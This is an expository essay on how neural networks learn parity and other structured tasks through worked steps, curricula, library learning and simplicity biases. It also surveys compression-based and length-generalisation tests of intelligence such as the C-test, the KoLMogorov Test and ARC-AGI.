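Suppose the answer is the parity of a hidden set of 32 bits out of 64. There are about $1.8\times10^{18}$ such sets. Neural networks learn by gradient training, which repeatedly nudges each parameter in the direction that reduces the average error. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a network that resembles neither has almost the same average error whichever of them is correct. A theorem used by Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, makes this precise. If $F$ limits the size of the gradient and there are $H$ possible rules, the variance of the gradient across those rules is at most

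$$\frac{F^2}{H}.$$

With $1.8\times10^{18}$ rules, the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden set is typically less than a billionth of $F$, so tiny calculation errors can obscure it.

Kim and Suzuki then group the 32 bits into pairs, the pairs into fours and so on, and give the network the parity of every group as well as the final answer. There are 31 steps, each the parity of two earlier entries. If bits are written as 1 and −1, the parity of two bits is their product, so multiplying a step by its two sources always gives 1. Over 100,000 examples, these products add up to 100,000 for the correct pair of sources. A wrong pair gives 1 and −1 at random, so its total is typically around 300. There are only about 97,000 possible pairs to distinguish across all 31 steps.

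Kim and Suzuki prove that, for inputs of $d$ bits, a one-layer transformer can pick out the right sources in a single large update, given a large enough $d$ and somewhat more than $d^2$ examples. Their experiments used small updates instead, with 64-bit inputs and 100,000 examples. For a hidden set of 32 bits, a network trained only on final answers never did better than guessing. A network that was given the correct earlier steps during training solved the task. When a network had to build on its own steps, its mistakes accumulated and it failed, even though its intermediate results were still compared with the correct ones. It succeeded once a filter blocked later steps until the earlier ones were reliable.

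Besides the steps, the network was given a fixed component that computes the parity of two bits, so training only had to find which bits to combine. The negative result covers only training on averaged gradients with small worst-case errors, and the proven gap is much weaker for a realistic number of examples than for an exponential one. A learner that can combine examples freely can use Gaussian elimination if it has the memory that Raz's bound requires, but elimination fails when some of the labels are wrong. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that the best known algorithm for noisy parity takes $2^{O(d/\log d)}$ time, and studies a setting in which seeing the steps makes the problem tractable.

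The steps need not appear in every example. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained transformers on the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training examples showed the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer. The models learned to produce long, correct solutions a quarter of the time and short guesses otherwise, which made them right 62.5% of the time. But when they always chose the most likely next symbol, they stopped after one symbol and did no better than chance, even after training on more than ten million examples.

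The threshold was reached when long examples made up one third of all examples, and a short calculation explains why. Let $p$ be the share of long examples. A long solution always begins with the first input bit, and a short guess matches that bit half the time. After writing that bit, a model therefore stops with probability $(1-p)/(1+p)$, which is more than half when $p$ is below one third.

Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and accuracy quickly rose to 100%. Suppose one repeatedly retrains the model on only its correct answers. All the long solutions are correct but only half the short guesses are, so the odds of a long solution double in each round, from 1:3 to 2:3 to 4:3. The reward made a method the model already used more common. The proof requires that worked examples not be exponentially rare. They attribute the earlier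 failure to a shortage of examples and rule out a lack of capacity.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes an intermediate form of help, in which the trainer reveals part of a worked solution and gradually withdraws it as the model improves. On a chain of small parity problems, this method succeeded at training set sizes where imitation followed by ordinary reinforcement learning failed.

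### Graded tasks in place of worked steps

A network can also develop its own intermediate steps if it is first trained on easier versions of the task. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a transformer feeds its internal state back to itself as extra input before it answers. As training advances, the problems get harder and the network is allowed to use more of these extra inputs, but the training does not specify what they should contain.

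In one test, a model is given two separate tree-shaped networks with the same layout and 20 points each, and must choose which of two points is connected to a given starting point. Guessing is right half the time. All the models in the table had the same architecture.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | 48.3% |
| Graded tasks, no extra inputs | 49.0% |
| Extra inputs, no grading | 47.8% |
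| Written shortest paths as worked steps | 63.5% |
| Graded stages and extra inputs, with intermediate points as targets | 99.9% |
| Graded tasks and extra inputs, final answers only | 99.9% |

The last method exceeded 95% accuracy after 51 passes through the data, while the version with intermediate targets took 132. Supplying intermediate steps is therefore not always the best way to help a network, which may learn more convenient steps on its own.

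The graded stages still give the network a lot of information about the solution. Gatmiry and colleagues also taught a network the parity of 10 hidden bits out of 20. In the first stage only the first bit varied, in the second only the first two, and so on. Once the network has mastered one stage, it only has to learn whether the next bit matters. It therefore answers 20 yes-or-no questions instead of choosing among 184,756 possible sets of 10 bits. The trainer never states the intermediate steps, but has to understand the task well enough to put one in each stage. In the graph task, the trainers also had to hide the two candidate answers in three-quarters of the training examples, because otherwise the network learned to copy one of them.

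### Building on earlier solutions

An agent might create its own sequence of tasks. In Schmidhuber's PowerPlay framework, a program searches for a new task and a change to the agent that lets the agent solve it. The program accepts the pair only if the old agent could not solve the new task and the changed agent can still solve all the earlier ones. It then repeats the search with the changed agent. The search favours pairs that take few bits to describe and little time to check.

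An agent could satisfy this rule by giving every new task its own unused piece of memory, as a lookup table does. Schmidhuber predicts that this will end when storage is full, if not before. The agent will then have to compress old solutions so that one short piece of code serves several tasks. He expects reuse to begin much earlier on many systems, because a solution built from existing code is often easier to find than one built from scratch.

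The first half of the prediction is partly a matter of definition. Once memory is full, an accepted change has to make room for the new task without losing an old one. But the rules don't guarantee that the search will find such a change in any reasonable time. Nor can the process continue for ever in a fixed memory. Each accepted agent solves a task that its predecessor couldn't and keeps all the earlier ones, so no agent ever recurs, and $S$ bits of storage allow at most $2^S$ of them. Schmidhuber wrote that experiments were needed to analyse these effects. His expectation of early reuse fits the capacity experiments, in which networks generalised with room to spare. (Reusing code across tasks is also not quite generalisation, since an agent may have been trained on every one of those tasks.)

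Library learning searches explicitly for shared code. The best-known system is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021. It searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, then rewrites the solutions to find routines they have in common. It adds a routine to its library if this reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. A neural network trained on the results guides the next search.

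Parity shows how this works. Suppose an agent's language has only "and", "or" and "not". It can write the parity of two bits as

`(a or b) and not (a and b)`,

which is 8 tokens, ignoring brackets. For four bits, it can replace each letter with the parity of a pair. There are four letters to replace and four operators to keep, so the expression grows to $4\times8+4=36$ tokens. If the agent names the two-bit routine `xor`, the four-bit version becomes

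`xor (xor a b) (xor c d)`,

with 7 tokens. The definition costs 11, for the name, two parameters and the original 8 tokens, which makes 18 in all. For eight bits the totals are 148 tokens without the routine and 26 with it.

The saving in search is far greater. There are about $3\times10^{30}$ strings of 36 tokens drawn from three operators and four letters, but only 2.1 million strings of 7 tokens when `xor` is added as an eighth symbol. However, the agent can't extract `xor` from a solution it hasn't found, so it first needs an easier task, such as two-bit parity, for which it has to try at most 390,625 strings of the right length. It also needs at least three such tasks before the routine reduces the total length. Two solutions for different pairs of bits take 16 tokens written out and 17 with the routine, while three take 24 and 20. Library learning therefore depends on the range of tasks,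 much as Gatmiry's method depends on their order.

In Ellis and colleagues' tests, the full system solved more held-out problems than a version that couldn't extend its library. Finding good routines was slow, but in 2023 Matthew Bowers and colleagues presented Stitch, which finds routines of similar quality thousands of times faster.

*A Compression-Inspired Framework for Macro Discovery* (Garcia, da Silva and Thomas, 2017) applied a similar idea to sequences of actions. The agent first learned to solve a few tasks, then ran a standard file-compression method over its successful routes, which stored each new sequence of moves. From nine steps to the right, for example, the method would store runs of two, three and four steps, and the agent could then describe the whole route with three symbols. It could also use the stored sequences as single actions in new tasks.

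| New tasks | Average score without stored sequences | Average score with them |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes on a 60-by-60 grid | −2,355 ± 641 | −2,017 ± 644 |
| Continuous mazes with 256 basic actions | −910 ± 200 | −753 ± 189 |
| Lunar landing simulation | −314 ± 44 | −247 ± 29 |

The average scores were higher, and therefore better, on all three, although the ranges overlap each time. In a simpler task, the agent had to choose between a small reward nearby and one a hundred times larger at the far end of a chain of states. Without stored sequences, it usually took the small reward, because random single steps rarely took it far enough to find the larger one.

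Compression alone was a poor guide to which sequences to keep. In the maze experiments, it produced 500 candidates, and an agent that received all of them learned much more slowly than one with only the basic moves. The stored sequences helped most after Garcia and colleagues ranked them by expected reward and removed those with similar effects.

### Simplicity as a built-in preference

DreamCoder and PowerPlay were designed to prefer short programs. Neural networks have a less obvious preference for simple functions, which Chris Mingard and colleagues examined in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) by choosing networks' parameters at random and seeing which functions they computed. Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, but random networks produced each simple function so much more often than each complex one that the two effects roughly cancelled out. Increasing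 the spread of the random parameters weakened this preference, and the networks then generalised worse on simple targets. By combining the preference with how well each function fitted the data, the researchers accurately predicted which functions trained networks would learn.

The tests used small functions of yes-or-no inputs, so the exact balance may not hold for larger networks. But the preference for simple rules exists before training. When such a network discovers a simple rule, its architecture and starting parameters have already made that rule likely.

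What counts as simple also depends on the network. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, break a function of bits down into parities of smaller groups. If there are $\omega$ groups of $D$ bits each, one of the main terms in their limit on a transformer's error grows in proportion to

$$\omega D^3.$$

By this measure, ten groups of two bits have a complexity of 80, while a single parity of 20 bits has a complexity of 8,000, a hundred times more, even though its description in Python is shorter. Lintilhac and Shaikh also cite evidence that transformers prefer functions that combine only a few bits at a time, which helps explain why parity is so hard for them to discover. This preference is useful for tasks whose regularities involve only a few bits at a time, but misleading for other tasks.

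The bound assumes that training finds parameters at least as small, and at least as insensitive to disturbance, as those of a network that Lintilhac and Shaikh constructed by hand. For the ten pairs of bits, a version that relies partly on measurement gives a non-vacuous guarantee from 8,192 examples. The fully proven version needs about two billion examples, although there are only about a million different 20-bit inputs.

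### Whether starting with a tight limit helps

If limited storage sometimes leads a learner to generalise, restricting the learner deliberately might help. Jeffrey Elman proposed this in his work on "starting small" in the early 1990s. He trained networks to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar, which included agreement between nouns and verbs separated by other clauses. As Clark and Thornton recount, ordinary training failed, but either of two changes made it work. Elman could present simple sentences before complex ones, or he could use the full mixture from the start but erase the network's memory after every three or four words, lengthening the interval as training went on. With a short memory, the network could learn only from the simpler patterns, so the limit had a similar effect to presenting simple sentences first.

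Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported the opposite in 1999. In their simulations, networks could learn similar grammars from the full language with no restriction on memory, and starting with simplified sentences made the results worse. The disadvantage grew when they made the language more realistic by limiting which nouns could go with which verbs. Such limits hint at which distant words belong together, even before a learner has mastered the grammar. Rohde and Plaut suggested that Elman's networks had failed on the full language because of his training settings, including very small starting parameters.

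The graph experiments by Gatmiry and colleagues don't settle the dispute. They show that gradually increasing the task's difficulty was essential there, but the number of extra inputs increased with it. No control gradually increased the difficulty while allowing all the extra inputs from the start, so the experiments can't show whether restricting those inputs early on helped.

A limit can also act on a whole chain of learners. Simon Kirby and colleagues studied this in 2015 with invented languages for sets of pictures. Pairs of people learned a language of random words and then used it to communicate. In one condition, each new pair learned from the words the previous pair had produced. In the other, the same pair kept using their language.

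A language can name three shapes in four patterns with 12 unrelated words, or with seven parts that speakers combine. The second kind is easier for a newcomer to learn. Languages passed down chains of learners developed combinable parts, while the words of pairs who kept talking to each other stayed largely unsystematic. In an earlier experiment by members of the same group, languages passed from learner to learner without any communication, and they shrank until one word covered many pictures. That makes the shortest language, but a listener can't tell which picture is meant.

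In these experiments, pressure to be learnable produced a useful structure only when there was also a need to tell the pictures apart. The participants were adults who already spoke languages built from reusable parts, and may have preferred that kind of structure from the start.

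## Tests that score compression directly

We can't tell from an agent's answers how it stores what it knows, as with Levesque's Books B and C. Several researchers have therefore proposed tests that score compression itself, or at least grade their questions by description length.

### Adding compression to the Turing test

Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, responded to thought experiments like Block's by requiring the machine to have a compressed representation of the subject it talks about, as well as to converse like a person. This excludes a lookup table, however good its replies are. They called the extension "non-behavioural" in the title of their 1998 version. The word fits because two machines that always give the same replies can now get different results. For example, McDermott's program for Aunt Bertha could pass, while the table he unrolls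 from it would fail.

The result has to depend on what the machine stores. The unrolled table also has a short description, but the machine stores the table, not that description. To find out how much a neural network stores, a judge would need measurements like those of Morris and colleagues.

A judge could instead ask the machine to compress some data, which is easier to check. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, lists Dowe and Hajek's proposal among tests of this kind. But a machine could take its conversation from a table and compress the data with an ordinary file compressor, meeting both requirements without using compression to converse.

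Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, replaced the conversation in Turing's test with text compression. The machine estimates the probability of each possible next character in a text, and an encoder uses these estimates to compress the text into a file, which is shorter when the predictions are better. Mahoney set the pass mark at 1.3 bits per character for text containing only lower-case letters and spaces, based on experiments in which people predicted the next character. He argued that optimal compression is harder than Turing's test, because a machine can pass that test by giving replies the judge finds plausible, without matching the full range of what people would say.

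The pass mark now looks too easy. Lotfi and colleagues found that the ordinary GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters needed 4.35 bits per token on new text. That is about 1.1 bits per character, at roughly four characters per token, yet few people would mistake a model this small for a person. The comparison is approximate, because GPT-2's text included capitals and punctuation.

Compression may rank models correctly even if no pass mark works. In 2024, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about 30 public language models and found that average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as the models needed fewer bits per character. The correlation was about −0.95. However, larger models trained on more data tend to do better on both measures, so the correlation doesn't show that compression produces the abilities the benchmarks test.

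The relationship may also no longer hold. Hernández-Orallo considers predictive accuracy on text a good proxy for the abilities of early language models but unsuitable for current ones. Models now receive further training after learning to predict text, and many reason at length before answering. Either change can greatly improve a model's abilities without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

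### Sequence puzzles graded in bits

In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test, in which the agent sees a series of letters and has to continue it. The C stands for comprehension. Programs in a very simple language generate the series, and the difficulty of each one depends on the best program that produces it. The measure is a variant of Levin's complexity,

$$Kt(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p)+\log_2\tau(p)\},$$

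where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits and $\tau(p)$ is the number of steps it takes to print $x$. This is roughly the logarithm of the time needed by the ordered search through programs that Schmidhuber describes. For example, a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps has a $Kt$ of 30 bits, and the search finds it within about a billion steps.

A series must have only one reasonable continuation. Hernández-Orallo gives the example a, b, c, a, which is acceptable because every short program that fits it continues with b. The series a, b, b, c, c is not acceptable because two programs of about equal length fit it but continue it differently. "Write the $n$th letter $n$ times" gives another c, while "write one a, then every letter twice" gives d. Showing one more letter would rule out one of them. This rule partly answers Damper's objection to the parity experiments, that nothing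 in the examples favoured one continuation over the others.

Hernández-Orallo (2013) reports in *Complexity distribution of agent policies* that a variant of $Kt$ accurately predicted which series people found difficult. He also warns that complexity does not always match difficulty. A long repeating pattern may take many bits to describe, but a solver only needs enough memory to notice the repetition. A random string has a very long description but no pattern to find, so solving it is impossible rather than difficult.

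The C-test uses description length to choose and grade the questions, then scores the agent on whether it generalises. The agent doesn't have to produce a short description. It could do well because it or its designer has seen similar series before.

Sanghi and Dowe (2003) demonstrated the second possibility on ordinary IQ tests by writing a program that regularly scored close to 100, the human average. Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo (2012) report in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that the program had only about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, and that it beat the human average on some tests. It worked because most of the questions came in a few formats, such as filling in a missing letter or number, that Sanghi and Dowe had identified beforehand. They suggest that a fixed list of questions with known answers is a weak test, and that Turing's test requires more intelligence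 because the judge can react to earlier replies.

Grading by $Kt$ doesn't remove this problem. A short program that searches the C-test's own language would eventually solve every item. A modern computer would need only seconds or minutes for 30-bit items, and each additional bit would double the time. Such a program does find short descriptions, but its score would depend mainly on how long it could run.

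Hernández-Orallo's new version, C-test ONE, replaces the simple language with a language model. A "program" is now a hint in ordinary words, such as "Hamlet soliloquy", that helps the model continue the series. A hint is measured by the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's probabilities, once the model has seen the visible terms. "Hamlet soliloquy" takes 37 bits and "Month names reversed" takes 39. If the model can continue a series unaided, the hint takes zero bits. C-test ONE then adds the logarithm of the number of tokens the model processes, as the equivalent of running time.

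One language model invented rules, and others checked the resulting items. Of 151 items, 107 gave consistent series. The reference model was Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Relative to this model, 71 of the 107 had no alternative continuation of similar complexity, and the model could continue 51 correctly when given a hint. Because the test's makers start from the rule, they can confirm an answer that neither they nor the reference model could have found from the series alone.

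Hernández-Orallo gave the items to twelve language models, which had to get five further terms right. Accuracy fell as $Kt$ rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The correlation was −0.78 without the running-time term in $Kt$, and −0.68 for a much simpler measure, the number of bits the reference model needs to encode the visible terms. Much of the correlation with $Kt$ could therefore come from how long or unfamiliar the visible series is.

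A check after the experiment also found items with a simpler reading than the intended one. In one, the series began with "Mary had a little lamb", and the models continued the rhyme. In another, the rule used only the last digit of each Fibonacci number, but every number shown was below 10, so they matched the ordinary Fibonacci sequence. Removing the faulty items strengthened the main correlation to −0.84.

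### Asking for the program itself

In *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a language model receives a list of numbers and has to write the shortest program that prints it. One example contains 74 numbers between 0 and 255, which take 592 bits to store. The list starts with some arbitrary numbers, counts up in threes, then in ones, then in fives, and ends by repeating seven of the arbitrary numbers. A program in a small language designed for such lists takes 320 bits, including 181 for the arbitrary numbers. Gzip, a common file compressor, doesn't shorten the list.

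The main experiments used 128-byte pieces of audio, human DNA and Wikipedia text, as well as synthetic lists like the example. The percentages in the table are the share of lists that a model's program reproduced exactly. The figures in brackets compare the length of the correct programs with the length of gzip's compressed versions of the same lists, and a figure below 1 means the programs were shorter.

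| Model | 8-bit audio | DNA | Text | Synthetic lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 15.0% (1.66) | 24.8% (2.06) | 6.5% (3.17) | 33.3% (2.18) |
| GPT-4o | 36.4% (1.43) | 50.3% (1.73) | 54.2% (1.94) | 44.7% (1.65) |
| SeqCoder-8B | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 92.5% (0.56) |

GPT-4o's 54.2% on text looks respectable, but it mostly reflects copying. Yoran and colleagues read a sample of correct programs from GPT-4o and the largest Llama model. For natural data, more than 95% simply contained the input and printed it back, sometimes in a roundabout way. For synthetic lists, only about 20% did. (The bracketed figures are somewhat unfair to these two models, because their programs were in Python and Yoran and colleagues measured length with gzip, which encodes short Python programs inefficiently.)

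SeqCoder-8B beat gzip comfortably on the synthetic lists. Yoran and colleagues had trained it on a million programs, paired with their outputs, from the same generator that produced the test lists. On natural data it almost never wrote a correct program. A model can therefore learn to compress one kind of data very well without gaining any general ability to compress.

Low scores are hard to interpret too. A short piece of audio may have no description much shorter than itself, in which case printing it back is nearly the best possible answer. Gzip saved only 3% when it compressed 8-bit audio in 16-byte pieces, compared with 38% on 128-byte pieces and 60% on a million bytes. But longer pieces were also harder for the language models, and Llama-3.1-405B's accuracy fell from 47.1% at 16 bytes to 14.2% at 128. The general-purpose models all date from 2024, so these figures may be a poor guide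 to current ones.

SuperARC, which Alberto Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues introduced in 2025, is based on algorithmic probability. This is the chance that a randomly chosen program prints a given string, and it is high for strings that have short programs:

$$m(x)=\sum_{p\ \text{prints}\ x}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is $-\log_2 m(x)$, up to a constant, where $m(x)$ is the probability that a random program outputs $x$. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, describe estimating it for short strings by running a very large number of small programs and counting how often each string appears. If one output in 1,024 is a particular string, its estimated complexity is 10 bits. For a longer string, one cuts it into blocks, adds up their estimates and adjusts for repeated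 blocks. In the worst case, the result is no better than an ordinary statistical measure of how varied the string is.

Hernández-Orallo, who designed a rival test, criticises SuperARC for using a fixed set of mostly binary sequences without checking that each has only one reasonable continuation. He says its central finding is that language models, when asked for the pattern behind a sequence, mostly return the equivalent of "print the sequence". That isn't necessarily a failure, because in an ordinary programming language the shortest program for a short binary string may well be an instruction to print it.

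Zenil and Ozelim, who also worked on SuperARC, ran a more precise test with Uthamacumaran. It concerns Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that combines the predictions of all programs that fit the data and gives shorter programs more weight. They had 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, predict digits produced by a set of about 178,000 programs. They compared the results with those of a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has already appeared. If a predictor gives that code a tenth of its total weight, it never needs more than $\log_2 10$, or 3.32, extra bits to encode the same digits, however many there are.

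After 24 digits, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind the simple code, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. Zenil and colleagues conclude that language models don't approximate Solomonoff induction, but the evidence is less clear for the best models. Over 256 digits, the shortfall of three of them levelled off at 7 to 13 bits, as it would for a predictor that gave the code a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,000. The models also gave some probability to symbols that the programs never produce, which increases their shortfall even if they have recognised the pattern. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from not knowing which symbols to expect.

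### ARC-AGI and learning from a few examples

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed. Levesque's Book A would score badly by this definition because it answers correctly only after someone has supplied every answer.

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to shrink a large object and give it the colour of some scattered dots. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge about objects, goals, counting, geometry and topology. Hernández-Orallo notes that algorithmic information theory inspired the test but plays no part in its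 scoring. People designed most of the puzzles by hand, and a puzzle's difficulty is judged by how well people do on it.

Compression can still be used to solve the puzzles. *MADIL* (2025) encodes a grid as its height and width, followed by the colour of each cell at $\log_2 10$ bits per cell, or about 332 bits for the cells of a 10-by-10 grid. A rule is worth adopting if stating it and then using it to describe the grids takes fewer bits in total than describing the grids without it.

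For one puzzle in *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021), stating the rule lengthened the model from 18 to 127 bits but shortened the description of the grids from 12,359 bits to 1,711. The output grids then took no bits, because the rule produced them from the inputs. The grid figures count each example ten times. If each example were counted once, the combined length of model and grids would still have fallen from about 1,254 bits to 299.

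Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, used the same principle in CompressARC, a neural network with 76,000 parameters. It starts each puzzle with random weights and trains on nothing but that puzzle. The network converts a block of random numbers into a full set of grids, including the missing answer. Training then reduces the sum of two costs:

- the bits needed to specify the random numbers, which grow as those numbers become less like ordinary noise;
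- the bits needed to correct any mistakes in the grids that the puzzle shows.

The missing grid adds nothing to the second term, whatever the network puts there. Liao and Gu expect that the process that gives the shortest description of the visible grids will fill in the missing one correctly.

In one puzzle, light blue lines divide the grid into boxes, and the colour of each side box depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 training steps, CompressARC had copied the lines. After 350, it gave most boxes the right colours, and by 1,500 it rarely made a mistake. At the end of training, only 4 of the 18 parts of its input still carried any information. They recorded the positions of the lines and which colour went with which direction, which is close to how a person would state the rule. Liao and Gu describe this as a lucky run. In some repeats, one of those four parts lost its information,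 and the network then usually failed to solve the puzzle.

CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. Liao and Gu compare it with other methods, but not all of the methods were tested on the same puzzles.

| Method | Learned from | Solved | Puzzle set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network (U-Net) | The puzzle itself | 0.75% | Public evaluation |
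| CompressARC | The puzzle itself | 20% | Public evaluation |
| Brute-force search for rules | Nothing | 40% | Private evaluation |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | ARC training and test puzzles | 40.3% | Public evaluation |
| OpenAI's o3 | Internet-scale data | 87.5% | Semi-private evaluation |

It is remarkable that a network can solve even some of these puzzles from two or three examples, but the comparison with the U-Net doesn't show that compression was responsible, because the two networks differ in structure as well as in what they minimise. Liao and Gu built CompressARC to treat rotated, reflected and recoloured puzzles alike, and gave it operations such as shifting a grid by one cell. They consulted the training puzzles while designing it, which may be one reason it does better on them.

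The program that Liao and Gu want to shorten contains the network's weights, which are different for every puzzle, but the two terms of the training loss don't count them. Even at one bit each, the weights would take 76,000 bits, far more than most of the puzzles. They may need much less than that, since training starts from random values that a short seed can reproduce. Without a measurement, though, CompressARC's success isn't evidence that it found a description that is short when the weights are included.

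Large models have since far exceeded these scores. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, has verified scores of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Claude Opus 5. Its newer test, ARC-AGI-3, puts the agent in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best score by a leading model was about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

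The most recent result, from 3 September 2026, is for GPT-6 Astra. The Foundation's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives scores for two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes observations to the model and manages its record of them. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the score to compare with other models, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing that record.

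These percentages measure accuracy, but efficiency in Chollet's sense also depends on experience and built-in knowledge. CompressARC solved a fifth of one puzzle set with almost no experience, and o3 solved most of another after training on an internet-sized collection of data. Comparing how efficiently they acquired their skill would require measuring that experience and the knowledge that Liao and Gu built into CompressARC.

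### Problems that the tests share

A natural way to score a compressor is to compare its result with the best possible one. Franz (2015), in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, proposes

$$r=\frac{|x|-|p|}{|x|-|p^{o}|},$$

where $|x|$ is the length of the data, $|p|$ the length of the program that the agent found, and $|p^{o}|$ the length of the best program. If an agent shortens 1,000 bits to 400 and the best program has 100, it scores 600/900, or two-thirds.

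But no general method can compute the length of the shortest program. Franz therefore uses Levin's measure and runs every program up to some length for a limited time. This makes $p^{o}$ computable, but the search is only practical for very simple data. Yoran and colleagues consider it an advantage that their test can never saturate, since someone might always find a shorter program. If scores stop improving, though, nobody can tell whether the agents have reached their limit or only noise is left.

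Scores also depend on the language used to write the descriptions. Changing the language can add a constant to Kolmogorov complexity. That constant hardly matters for a gigabyte of data, but it can exceed the whole length of a short test item. In C-test ONE, the point at which GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted accuracy falls below one-third depends partly on the reference model. It is 190 bits with Qwen3-14B, 178 with Phi-4-reasoning and 283 with the smaller Qwen3-8B, though 283 bits is beyond the hardest item that Qwen3-8B could certify. Zenil and colleagues reply that, for small programs, different natural choices of machine generally give similar estimates.

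A language model is a convenient reference because it already contains much of what people know. Franz points out that the first digits of π may not contain enough information for a solver to identify them. Someone who has learned trigonometry can describe them in a word. Penalising such knowledge leaves out much of what makes compression useful, but if a test allows it, the score partly measures what the agent learned beforehand.

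Finally, the designer may have done some of the compression. Franz quotes the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg's complaint that most of an algorithm's intelligence lies in its programmer's tuning. The complaint fairly describes Sanghi and Dowe's program, and partly describes CompressARC. It may also apply to Astra's two scores, which differ by 37 percentage points although the model is the same. Software that manages an agent's record can do much of the compression that the agent would otherwise have to do, as in the experiments by Chittepu and colleagues.

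One remedy is to count everything the agent relies on. If a language model is needed to decompress a file, its parameters belong in the total. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with 8 billion parameters holds about 3.6 gigabytes, so the total would far exceed the one megabyte of data that Yoran and colleagues used for each kind of sequence. A program that a model writes can run without the model, so the length of the description should exclude the model, though that length doesn't measure how much work it took to find the program.

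## Tests that make the task larger than anything stored

Other tests make the task too large for an agent to store the answers, as in Levesque's Summation Room, rather than trying to measure descriptions. Success then suggests that the agent is using a general rule.

### Short sums in training, long ones in the test

If leading zeros are allowed, there are $10^{10}$ pairs of five-digit numbers. Each sum takes about 18 bits, so a table of all the sums would fill about 22 gigabytes, which many phones could hold. There are $10^{100}$ pairs of 50-digit numbers, far too many for any table. Shieber's sampling bound implies that a thousand random problems are more than enough to tell whether an agent can add 50-digit numbers in general.

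A network cannot store a table of answers for all 40-digit numbers, but it could still have learned a method that works only up to the lengths it trained on. Researchers therefore train on short inputs and test on longer ones. Mustakim and Lehnert's lattice agent was tested in a similar way, starting at distances far beyond those in its training. Success on the longer inputs is called length generalisation.

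Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) tried to predict when transformers can extend a task to inputs longer than those they were trained on, in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*. They used RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer's layers can do, and restricted it to a version called RASP-L, which has no loops and almost no arithmetic on positions. They conjectured that a transformer will probably extend a task to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if the training examples are varied enough to rule out shorter programs that work only on those examples. This is a form of the compression argument, in which the network tends to learn the shortest program that fits its data, when programs are written in a language suited to the network.

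The results fitted the conjecture. Networks that had learned to count through sequences of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of 150. Networks trained to sort or to find the most common symbol also generalised to longer inputs. All three tasks have short RASP-L programs. Zhou and colleagues could find no such program for ordinary addition or parity, and accuracy on those tasks was no better than chance when inputs were five symbols longer than those in training.

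Addition is hard for a transformer because the transformer writes the leftmost digit first, while carries come from the right. It also has to match digits in the same column. Zhou and colleagues removed both obstacles by labelling each column with a letter, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7, and having the network write the answer backwards, as b1a9. Most networks trained on sums of more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through every column.

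With the labels but the usual order of digits, networks generalised to longer random sums but failed when the carries were long. An incoming carry affects the next column only if the two digits in its own column add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. In random sums, a digit therefore rarely depends on columns more than a few places away, and a network can do well in training with a rule that uses only the nearby columns. When Zhou and colleagues trained networks on a balanced mixture of short and long carries, the networks could also generalise to longer sums in the usual order.

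The column labels give the network part of the method, so these successes don't show that a network can discover addition on its own. The failures are also weaker evidence for the conjecture than they appear, because failing to write a short program doesn't prove that none exists. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, point out that RASP-L lacks the full formal definition such a proof would need.

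They replaced the conjecture with a theorem about an idealised learner. For each length $n$, the learner picks a transformer that is correct on every input up to length $n/2$ and nearly minimises a complexity penalty. Suppose one fixed algorithm solves the task at all lengths and uses positions only in ways that repeat regularly or depend on nearby symbols. Then, for large enough $n$, the chosen transformer is also correct up to length $n$. The theorem doesn't specify how large $n$ must be, and real networks see only a sample of inputs and train without that exact penalty. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a task is easy to learn just because a short program solves it, since a large network with random starting parameters mixes many computations together and may not find the short one.

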